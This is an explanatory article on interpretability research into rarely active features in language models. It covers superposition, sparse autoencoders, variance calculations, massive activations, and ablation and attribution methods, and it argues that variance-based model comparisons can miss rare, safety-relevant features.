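# Rarely Active Features in Neural Networks: Their Variance, Their Effect on Behaviour, and Comparisons Between Models

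## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Rarely active features are properties of the input that a neural network represents internally but that occur in very few inputs. In a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, they may include properties relevant to safety, such as whether a request is harmful or a passage contains dangerous technical knowledge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, ask how much of a network's activity these features account for and how strongly they affect its output. A feature can account for little of the activity and still strongly affect the output, so some common methods for comparing two models may overlook the features that matter most for safety.

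### Activations and variance

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's *activation*, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel. Every component reads from it and adds its output back, so the activation at a given depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

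Variance along a direction can be pictured in two dimensions. Suppose a model held only two numbers per token. Ten thousand tokens could then be plotted as ten thousand points on a sheet of paper. Suppose also that these points formed a long, thin cloud lying at an angle. A *direction* is an arrow through the middle of the cloud. Dropping each point perpendicularly onto the arrow's line gives one number per token, called its projection. The variance along that direction is the average squared distance of the projections from their mean. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, which runs along the length of the cloud. The second is at right angles to it, across the width. If the variance is 9 along the length and 1 across the width, the total is 10, and the first principal component accounts for 90 per cent of it.

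If one token in a thousand also had some property that shifted its point three units sideways, off the cigar, most of those ten points would sit visibly apart from the rest. But they would raise the total variance by less than 0.1%.

### Features and neurons

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. Most of this research treats it as a direction in activation space, with a strength that varies from token to token. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. The evidence favours the weak version. Adding a direction to the activations can shift behaviour in the expected way, but researchers have also found representations spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally affect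 what the model does. A study of whether rare features affect behaviour can't use that requirement, because it would make the answer yes by definition.

Many neurons, meaning single numbers in the list, are "polysemantic": they respond to more than one feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The cause can be trivial. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features remain perfectly separate. A less trivial cause is that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

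### Superposition

*Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write it as

$$y = Az.$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, $y$ is the activation with its $m$ numbers, and each column of $A$ is the direction of one feature, with $m < n$. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some columns must overlap. The cost shows up when a later layer tries to read a feature back. If every column $a_i$ has length 1, projecting the activation onto the direction of feature $i$ gives

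$$a_i \cdot y = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, z_j.$$

The first term is the strength of the feature itself. The sum is *interference*: activity along its direction that comes from other features.

Sparsity makes this tolerable. The sum has a term for every other feature, but a term vanishes when its feature is inactive, so if only a few features are active on any token, almost all the terms vanish. The overlaps can also be small. The Welch bound, a classical result, allows the largest overlap among 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B to be as low as about 0.02, where 1 means that two directions coincide. The largest overlap in real networks may be higher.

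*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Red, green and blue become three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −1/2. A pure red of strength 1 reads as 1 on the red arrow and −1/2 on the other two. A rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the false readings and recovers the colour exactly. Recovery can fail when all three colours are present. For example, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane, so no later computation can tell them apart. If at most two of the three are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

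The rectifier matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so the activation is $z_1 - z_2$. Each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. A rectifier recovers both correctly unless both are on, and it explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 99 per cent when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

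Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest, as long as the features were usually active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, much as principal component analysis would.

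A network can also fail to represent a feature because it is rare. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model with up to 10,000 equally important features and found that a layer below a critical width leaves some of them almost unrepresented. When the features differ in how often they occur, the rarest are the most likely to be left out. In Elhage and colleagues' work, which weighted errors by importance, a feature's importance also helped determine whether the network represented it. These toy results suggest that a narrow model may not represent a rare feature at all unless that feature does a lot to reduce the training loss. How far these results apply to language models is less certain, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's unproven hypotheses.

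### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, one can try to recover that set from the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that attempts this by learning to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary.

- **Encoding.** The SAE multiplies the activation $y$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a rectifier: $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e y + b_e)$. The result $c$ has many more entries than $y$, and most of them should be zero.
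- **Decoding.** It then adds up one learned direction for each nonzero entry, scaled by that entry: $\hat{y} = W_d c + b_d$. The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions.

Training adjusts both steps to make the following loss small, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the sum of the entries of $c$, which weakly encourages the autoencoder to use few units. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As Shu and colleagues explain, a high $\lambda$ forces more entries to zero but loses information, while a low one gives a faithful reconstruction that is harder to interpret. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest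 entries.

Without some pressure towards sparsity, the directions would be arbitrary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a rotated dense code rebuilds the activations just as well as the original, whereas most rotations of a sparse code destroy its sparsity. Principal component analysis describes the whole dataset with a few directions and uses all of them on every token. By contrast, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in their primer in *Position* that an SAE may have more directions than the activation has dimensions but uses only a handful at a time. Their examples of what the units respond to include the Byzantine Empire and the dangers of bleach and ammonia.

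A *latent* is one unit of an SAE, with its encoding weights and decoding direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as a learned feature of the SAE and not of the data, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise reserves "feature" for a concept the model operates on. A latent may match such a feature, a fragment of one, or nothing the model uses. Rare features call for particular care because the loss averages squared error over all tokens, so a direction that helps on one token in a million reduces the loss very little.

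### Firing rate, ablation and steering

A latent fires, or is active, on a token when its entry in $c$ is above zero. Its *firing rate* $p$ is the share of tokens in a stated dataset on which it fires. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted the latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 15,973 exceeded this rate. In the largest dictionary, which had 1,048,576 latents, only 249,566 did, so about three quarters fired less often or never. The sample was 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 100,000 tokens. A latent at the threshold therefore fired about ten times, and a sample of this size cannot distinguish a latent that fires on one token in a million from a dead latent, which never fires.

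Seeing a latent fire does not establish whether it affects the network's output, so researchers test this by intervening. In *ablation*, they set the latent's contribution to zero, or to its average, and measure how the output changes. Zero-ablation replaces the activation $y$ with $y - c_j d_j$, where $c_j$ is the latent's strength and $d_j$ its direction, and the rest of the network runs on the altered activation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied this to latents that fire on a single vocabulary item. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, deleting such a latent lowered the model's score for that token. In one family of SAEs, however, the token stayed close to its original rank among the candidates at least 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that other latents carry the same information.

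*Steering* instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $y + \alpha d_j$, to test whether the behaviour appears or changes. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic used it to make a chatbot bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses. Zhao summarises ablation as evidence that a direction is necessary for a behaviour on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. Both can push the network into states it would never reach on its own, so a dramatic effect may not occur in normal operation.

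### The argument in four premises

These terms are enough to state an argument about safety-relevant features, meaning those tied to refusal, deception or dangerous knowledge.

1. Safety-relevant features fire rarely.
2. Features that fire rarely contribute little to the variance of the activations.
3. On the inputs where they fire, these features decide the model's output.
4. Similarity scores that weight directions by variance, such as linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), barely register features that contribute little variance.

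**Conclusion:** a high score on such a measure does not show that two models share their safety-relevant features.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 makes the conclusion matter, because a score loses nothing by ignoring features that have no effect. Any one of the premises could be false while the other three are true.

How rarely a latent activates depends on the dataset. A latent that detects harmful requests may almost never activate on encyclopedia articles but activate on every prompt in a test set of harmful requests. A behaviour that matters for safety might also depend on features that are active most of the time.

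A rarely active feature can still have high variance, because variance grows with the square of the feature's strength when it fires. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, at a hundred times the strength of a common one, can contribute more variance than the common one. The variance along a rare feature's direction may also be large because of interference from other features that overlap with it.

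The claim about outputs is the easiest to test experimentally. A feature may fire without changing the output, or a duplicate may take over when researchers delete it. From Sarkar and Deka's smallest dictionary to their largest, the number of latents above the firing threshold grew 15.6-fold, while the number above a fixed threshold of estimated influence grew only 4.35-fold. Their estimate averages over all inputs, though, so it would give a low rank to a latent that had a very large effect on a few tokens and none elsewhere.

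How well a variance-weighted score reflects a feature depends largely on the inputs. If someone compares two models only on harmful requests, the relevant features are active often, and the score may then reflect them well.

Even if all four premises hold, a high score could still be indirect evidence that two models share rare features. Models that agree on their frequent features may have had similar training, which might have given them the same rare features too. A low score is not decisive either. Liu and colleagues show that two networks with identical features can score close to zero on linear CKA when they pack those features into few dimensions in different ways.

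## How much variance a rarely active feature contributes

The variance that a rarely active feature adds to the activations can mostly be calculated from how often the feature fires, how strong it is when it fires, and how much that strength varies. An ordinary rare feature adds little, which supports the second premise. In real language models, however, a few tokens have values so extreme that they can account for most of the variance.

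### The variance formula

Suppose a feature is active on a small share $p$ of tokens and has strength zero on the rest. On the tokens where it is active, its strength $z$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from features of nearly this kind.

The average strength over all tokens is $p\mu$, because the inactive tokens add only zeros. The average squared strength is $p(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

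$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = p(\mu^2 + \sigma^2) - p^2\mu^2 = p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\sigma^2.$$

The first term comes from the feature switching on and off, and the second from differences in its strength while it is on. If the feature's direction has length 1 and the feature fires independently of the others, the sum of the two terms is its *variance contribution*, the amount it adds to the total variance of the activations. For a rare feature, $1-p$ is almost 1, so the contribution is close to the firing rate $p$ times the average squared strength when active. Halving the firing rate therefore roughly halves the contribution, while doubling the strength quadruples it.

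In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard dataset, firing rates range from 40 per cent down to 0.05 per cent, while mean strengths only fall from 5 to 4. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, the formula gives a variance of about 6.1 for the most common feature and 0.008 for the rarest, about 750 times less. Nearly all of the difference comes from the firing rate. These figures ignore the dataset's rules about which features can fire together.

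### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, as those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B do, and choose units in which their total variance is 1. On each token 64 features are active, each with a squared size of 1/64, or a strength of 1/8. These numbers fit together. The features are nearly perpendicular, so their squared sizes roughly add up, and 64 × 1/64 = 1. (The example treats the average activation as close to zero.)

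Now suppose that one feature fires on one token in 100,000, with the same strength as the rest. Its contribution is

$$p(1-p)\mu^2 \approx 10^{-5} \times \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one part in 6.4 million. To contribute even 1 per cent of the total at this firing rate, it would need to be about 250 times as strong as an ordinary feature. Rare latents tend, if anything, to be weaker than common ones when they fire.

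The estimate does not depend heavily on the assumption that features fire independently. If another feature always fires alongside the rare one, and their directions overlap by a typical 1/64, this changes the rare feature's contribution by about 3 per cent. Even if all 63 features that fire alongside it overlapped with it by this amount and with the same sign, its contribution would only triple.

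Rare features can together contribute a substantial share of the variance even when each contributes very little. If a million equally common features shared the activity in this example, each would fire on about six tokens in 100,000 and contribute one millionth of the variance, but together they would account for all of it. Real dictionaries fall somewhere between this case and one in which a few features dominate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that typically only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of an SAE's latents fire on more than 90 per cent of inputs, though the share reached 10 per cent in one SAE. Among less common latents, the firing rate declines gradually. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) ranks the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, by firing rate. In a dictionary of about 16,000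 latents, the rate falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.74 between the 100th latent and the 10,000th.

On that curve, the 10,000th latent fires about a thirtieth as often as the 100th. But the latents ranked from 1,000 to 10,000 produce nearly two thirds of all firings between ranks 100 and 10,000, and they would contribute the same share of the variance if all latents in that range fired equally strongly. The true features may follow a different curve, since one latent can absorb part of what another represents, and several latents can split a single feature.

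### Variance along a direction

The variance along the rare feature's direction is much larger than the variance the feature contributes. The variances along any 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to the total, so a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of the total, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. This is about 1,560 times the rare feature's contribution. If the feature's direction is typical, more than 99.9 per cent of the variance along it is interference, the activity that other features cause.

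Calculating from the overlaps between directions gives the same figure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the overlap between two random directions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Here it is about 1/64, so an active feature with strength 1/8 shifts the reading along the rare direction by about 1/8 × 1/64 = 1/512, up or down. With 64 such features active, the squared shifts add up to 64 × (1/512)² = 1/4,096.

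A single feature whose direction overlaps with the rare feature's can also add more variance along that direction than the rare feature does. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dataset, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would crowd a model the size of Gemma-2-2B to a similar degree. In the worked example, a feature with an overlap of 0.15 that fires on one token in 100 adds about 22 times as much variance along the rare direction as the rare feature does.

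A later layer can still detect the feature easily, even though the feature contributes very little of the variance. The interference has a standard deviation of 1/64, and the feature's strength of 1/8 is eight times that. If the layer responds only to readings above five standard deviations, and the interference roughly follows a bell curve, then interference alone crosses the threshold on about three tokens in ten million. The feature fires on 100 in ten million, and the layer misses almost none of them.

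This is also why the last principal components are the wrong place to look for rare features. They are the directions along which all features together vary least, so a rare feature would lie among them only if its direction were almost perpendicular to every common feature. A network in superposition has little room to give many features such a direction. If the directions in the example are random, each principal component contains on average 1/4,096 of the rare direction's squared length, and the last 100 together contain only about 2.4 per cent of it.

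Training may arrange directions less randomly than this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines an autoencoder that represents thousands of words in 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words are in linear superposition, an arrangement that exploits correlations between features. The other 4,073 need a nonlinear step to filter out interference. A network might likewise give a rare but important feature a direction that overlaps unusually little with the others, and the variance along that direction would then be low. The average of 1/4,096 is a reasonable first guess, but the variance for a particular feature has to be measured.

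The reverse inference is safer, because a feature that contributes a lot of variance must lie along a direction with at least that much, unless other features cancel it. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in AlphaEarth, a model that represents places on the Earth's surface, the SAE latents with the most energy point along the leading principal components. For each of the first three components, the activity of the closest latent correlates with the component at 0.69 to 0.83. These latents mainly encode location. They probably align with the leading components because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, which favours directions with large variance.

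### The same feature on other data

A firing rate belongs to a feature and a dataset together, and so does a variance contribution. Suppose that the rare feature in the worked example represents requests for help with making a weapon, and that someone assembles prompts on which it fires half the time. Its strength is unchanged, but its contribution is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 0.004,$$

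or about 0.4 per cent of the original total. That is 25,000 times as much as before, and 16 times the average interference along its direction. The contribution overtakes the interference once the feature fires on about 1.6 per cent of tokens.

A feature that fires more often can contribute less variance. With $\sigma$ fixed at zero, the formula peaks at $p = 1/2$ and returns to zero at $p = 1$, because a feature that is always on at the same strength only shifts the average. If its strength varied by a tenth of its mean, it would contribute about 0.016 per cent in a dataset made up entirely of requests that activate it. A test set meant to bring out a safety-relevant feature therefore needs prompts without the feature as well as prompts with it.

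*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives figures for a real model on a narrow dataset, taken from a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. At the last token of these prompts, the latent most selective for a name accounts for 3.4 per cent of the variance, and 15 such latents together account for 30.7 per cent. These shares measure how well the chosen latents reconstruct the activations, so they are not exactly variance contributions. A share of 3.4 per cent is large for one latent, and it would probably be much smaller on ordinary text, where few tokens come at the end of such a sentence. Even on this dataset, most of the variance lies in latents that the study did not interpret.

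### Massive activations

A rare feature can dominate the variance if it is strong enough, because the formula squares its strength. Language models have something like this, called *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few of the activation's dimensions on a few tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components write the extreme values into the residual stream. The components that follow usually add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those dimensions, so the extreme values persist until a late component cancels them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction. The affected tokens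 are mostly the first token of a text and separators such as full stops and line breaks. In seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so the cause for the first token is almost always its position rather than the word.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures how much variance this produces in the middle layers of ten language models run on Wikipedia text. Its measure, $w_1$, is the share of the total variance along the first principal component (PC1). It ranged from about 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Training creates this dominance, since PC1 held more than 92 per cent of the variance in the middle of a trained Pythia-160M but only 4 to 5 per cent in copies with random weights.

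In their figures for GPT-2, about 1.4 per cent of tokens had very large activations, and PC1 held 96.9 per cent of the variance. If those tokens caused nearly all of it, the formula implies that the extra component was about 47 times the typical size of everything else in an activation. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, PC1's share fell from 96.7 to 3.9 per cent in GPT-2 and from 96.6 to 2.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. It barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, because massive activations in that model also occur at later positions.

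The worked example leaves out massive activations. If it included a component as dominant as Qwen's, the rare feature's share of the total variance would fall from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the feature itself would be unchanged.

### A function with little content

Massive activations help create "attention sinks", tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, must always distribute a fixed amount of attention, and many put most of it on a sink when no earlier token is useful. Sun and colleagues explain that the model rescales each activation to a standard length before a component reads it. When a few enormous values dominate that length, rescaling shrinks everything else and leaves nearly the same vector on every affected token. Heads can learn to use this vector as a default target. The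 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sinks' contribution to a head's output as a stable bias that hardly depends on the input.

To test how much the models rely on PC1, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along it with the overall average. Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, which ruins the model, while the same change along random directions left it at about 2.59. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token's position instead returned GPT-2 and Llama almost exactly to their original losses, so the part of PC1 that affects their predictions is nearly the same for every text at a given position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, which makes sense if separators at varying positions also carry its massive activations.

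PC1, which has 99.9 per cent of the variance, is of little use for identifying what a text is about. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognize sentiment, news topics and emotions from a model's activations. On Qwen, the classifiers were right 86.2 per cent of the time with the full activation, 86.3 per cent with PC1 removed, and 38.7 per cent with PC1 alone, which is close to guessing.

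The size of massive activations also depends partly on arbitrary design choices. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different architectures. The standard version reached a maximum activation of 3,818. Adding an extra rescaling step after each component reduced the maximum to 520, while the attention sinks remained and the model predicted text slightly better. High variance therefore doesn't indicate meaningful content, and two equally good designs can have largest activations that differ several-fold.

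### How a dominant direction distorts measurements

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance its reconstruction explains. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained share into a part along PC1 and a part outside it:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{outside}}.$$

Here each $U$ is the fraction of the variance in that part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

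$$\frac{U_{\text{outside}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It is about 4.5 when PC1 accounts for 78 per cent of the variance and about 890 when PC1 accounts for 99.89 per cent, as in Qwen. Their Qwen SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but did not explain 33.0 per cent of the variance outside PC1. The approximation matched their measurements to within 0.2 per cent.

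The table gives results for five of the models. The last two columns compare SAEs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. A latent counts as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a latent in the other SAE.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 missed | Top 50 latents that recur | All latents that recur |
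|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 87% | 58% |

The top 50 are the latents whose ablation raised the model's prediction loss most. In five of the ten models, an average of about 47 of these 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. One would expect the top 50 to recur more often than the rest, because the model and its data should determine their directions more firmly, and they did in both Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant. Some failure to recur is normal. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which Delisle and Tan cite, found that only 30 per cent of latents matched between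 runs on Llama-3-8B.

Delisle and Tan attribute the problem to the many ways an SAE can reconstruct a single direction. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or two latents that lie 80 degrees to either side of it and whose sideways parts cancel. Both reconstruct PC1 perfectly, and the TopK rule does not favour the first because it limits only the number of active latents. Each run therefore settles on a different set of latents. If a researcher deletes one latent of such a pair, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, which leaves an error 2.8 times as large as the original signal. This does damage the model's predictions, but the damage mostly reflects how the SAE divided up PC1.

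Two further experiments support this explanation. In four models, deleting only the sideways part of each top latent reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the latents' strengths to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction. Two latents that are each at 80 degrees to a direction need nearly six times the total strength of one latent aligned with it, so the penalty favours the aligned latent.

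Many public SAEs largely avoid this distortion because their developers rescaled the activations or left out special tokens. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, for instance, excluding 0.8 per cent of tokens reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. Delisle and Tan also tested two remedies. One is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the recurrence of the top latents to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models, and reduced the error outside PC1 by a third in Qwen but by less than 5 per cent elsewhere. The simpler remedy is to keep the existing SAE and exclude from the ranking the few latents that point partly along PC1.

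The simpler remedy also led to latents with a more specific effect on the output. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their values from one sentence into another, to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". For Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32 per cent of the time after they dropped the latents aligned with PC1.

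## What it means for a rare feature to decide an output

The third premise is that safety-relevant features decide the model's output where they fire. Researchers support such claims with ablation, steering, or attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablation. These methods can produce different results for the same feature.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A latent is *necessary* for an output on a given input if ablating the latent changes the output. It is *sufficient* if adding its direction produces the output on an input that would otherwise lead to a different one. For example, if a model refuses a harmful request but complies when a researcher ablates a latent, the latent was necessary for that refusal. If adding the latent's direction makes the model refuse a harmless request it would otherwise answer, the latent is sufficient for refusal in that context.

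A component can be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". An attention head passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron combines it with "Peace". To test each part, they copy its activations between a run that contains these words and one that does not. The behaviour disappears when the head's output is replaced with its output from the run without the words, so the head is necessary. Copying the head's original output into the run without the words does not bring the behaviour back, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", but copying in the neuron's output does.

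The opposite happens when a model has redundant components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, several components can each be sufficient to flip a decision although none is necessary. Copying in any one component's full signal flips the decision, but deleting any one component moves it by only half of the one unit needed to flip it. A rare feature might behave like this if the model stores it twice, or if an SAE splits it between two latents. Researchers could then delete either latent, see no change in the decision and wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant.

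Steering results also need careful interpretation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an intervention that changes behaviour identifies one way of controlling it, but other pathways may produce it just as well. Zhao adds that steering may bypass the earlier computation that would normally have activated the feature. A steering experiment therefore shows what a model does once a feature is active, but not whether the model would ever activate the feature on that input.

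A feature can also change an output without deciding it. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the log-odds of refusal from 5 to 3. The probability of refusal falls from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent, so the model still refuses almost every time. In Cho and colleagues' check on Llama-3.1-8B, ablation shifted a token's score by more than 0.1 for 69.7 per cent of single-token latents, but the token nearly always stayed close to its original rank. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated single latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the model's first choice of next token changed in only 1.7 to 11 per cent of cases. So most ordinary latents do not decide the next token by themselves, even where they are active. Features tied to refusal or deception could be different, but showing that would require separate evidence.

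### Attribution

Rerunning a model for every latent on every input is slow when an SAE may have a million latents. *Attribution* estimates all the ablation effects at once. Let $F$ be some measure of the output, such as the score of one token, and let a latent have strength $c_j$ and direction $d_j$. Then

$$F(y - c_j d_j) - F(y) \approx -c_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla F(y).$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation, and a single backward pass through the model computes it. Multiplying the gradient by a latent's strength and direction gives an estimate of that latent's effect on the output. OpenAI has used attribution in case studies of unwanted behaviour.

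The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's activation, which can be badly wrong for the features that matter most. Suppose a latent raises the log-odds of refusal from −5 to 5, and so raises the probability of refusal from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent. The latent clearly decides the output, but the probability curve is almost flat near 99.3 per cent, so the gradient predicts that ablation would lower the probability by only 6.6 percentage points. The true fall is 98.7 points. Measuring log-odds instead of probability removes the error in this example, but in a real model, later layers can make the response nonlinear in ways that no choice of output measure will correct.

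Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how far the approximation holds in four language models. When they steered by as much as a latent's greatest observed activation, attribution had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that amount, its estimate was off by more than half for most latents. Steering experiments often use large multiples, so an attribution estimate that is accurate at a feature's natural strength may predict their results poorly.

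### Conditional and average effects

Ablating a latent that is not active changes nothing. A latent's *average effect* over all inputs is therefore its firing rate times its *conditional effect*, the average over only those inputs where it fires:

$$\text{average effect} = p \times \text{conditional effect}.$$

Researchers often measure the effect of ablating a feature as a KL divergence, in nats, which is zero when ablation leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. If a model were certain of a token and ablation cut that token's probability to 13.5 per cent, the divergence would be 2 nats.

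Suppose one latent fires on one token in 100,000 and has a conditional effect of 2 nats. Its average effect is 0.00002 nats. Another latent fires on one token in ten, and ablating it on those tokens changes the output by only 0.001 nats. Its average effect is 0.0001 nats, five times that of the first. A ranking by average effect would therefore put the second latent above the first, although its conditional effect is 2,000 times smaller.

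Sarkar and Deka's threshold for a causally active latent applies to an average attribution score, so a latent that fires less often needs a higher score when it does fire. For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold is about 0.0000036. A latent that fires on one token in ten passes if its score averages 0.000036 on the tokens where it fires, whereas one that fires on one token in 100,000 needs an average of 0.36 on those tokens. Rare latents may also be missing from the sample. The main calculation used 200 prompts, with a setting that restricts it to the last token of each. If only activity at that token counts, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing at all.

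In an example from the same study, averaging attribution scores over general text hid the latents that matter most for a narrow task. Earlier research had identified 56 latents that the small model Pythia-70m uses for subject–verb agreement. On prompts from that task, the 5 per cent of latents with the highest attribution scores included 55 of the 56. On general text, the top 5 per cent included only 4 per cent of the 56, about as many as a random choice of the same size would.

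Another shortcut is to multiply a latent's average strength by the output's average sensitivity to it, which can be even more misleading. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000 at strength 10. On those tokens the output changes by 0.2 for each unit of strength, and on all others it does not respond to the latent's direction. Ablating the latent then changes the output by 2 where it fires and by 0.002 on average. The shortcut multiplies the average strength of 0.01 by the average sensitivity of 0.0002 and gives 0.000002, which is a thousand times too small.

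The missing part is a covariance: the output is sensitive exactly when the latent is active. For ablation at one position, Guo and colleagues write the attribution as

$$-\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma),$$

where $z$ is the latent's strength and $\Gamma$ is the output's sensitivity to its direction. Rare firing makes $z$ vary greatly relative to its average, so the second term can be much larger than the first. In the example it is 999 times as large.

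A latent's average effect measures how much it contributes to a model's predictions overall, but it is the wrong quantity for predicting how the model will behave when a user asks for a dangerous recipe.

### Firing rate and effect

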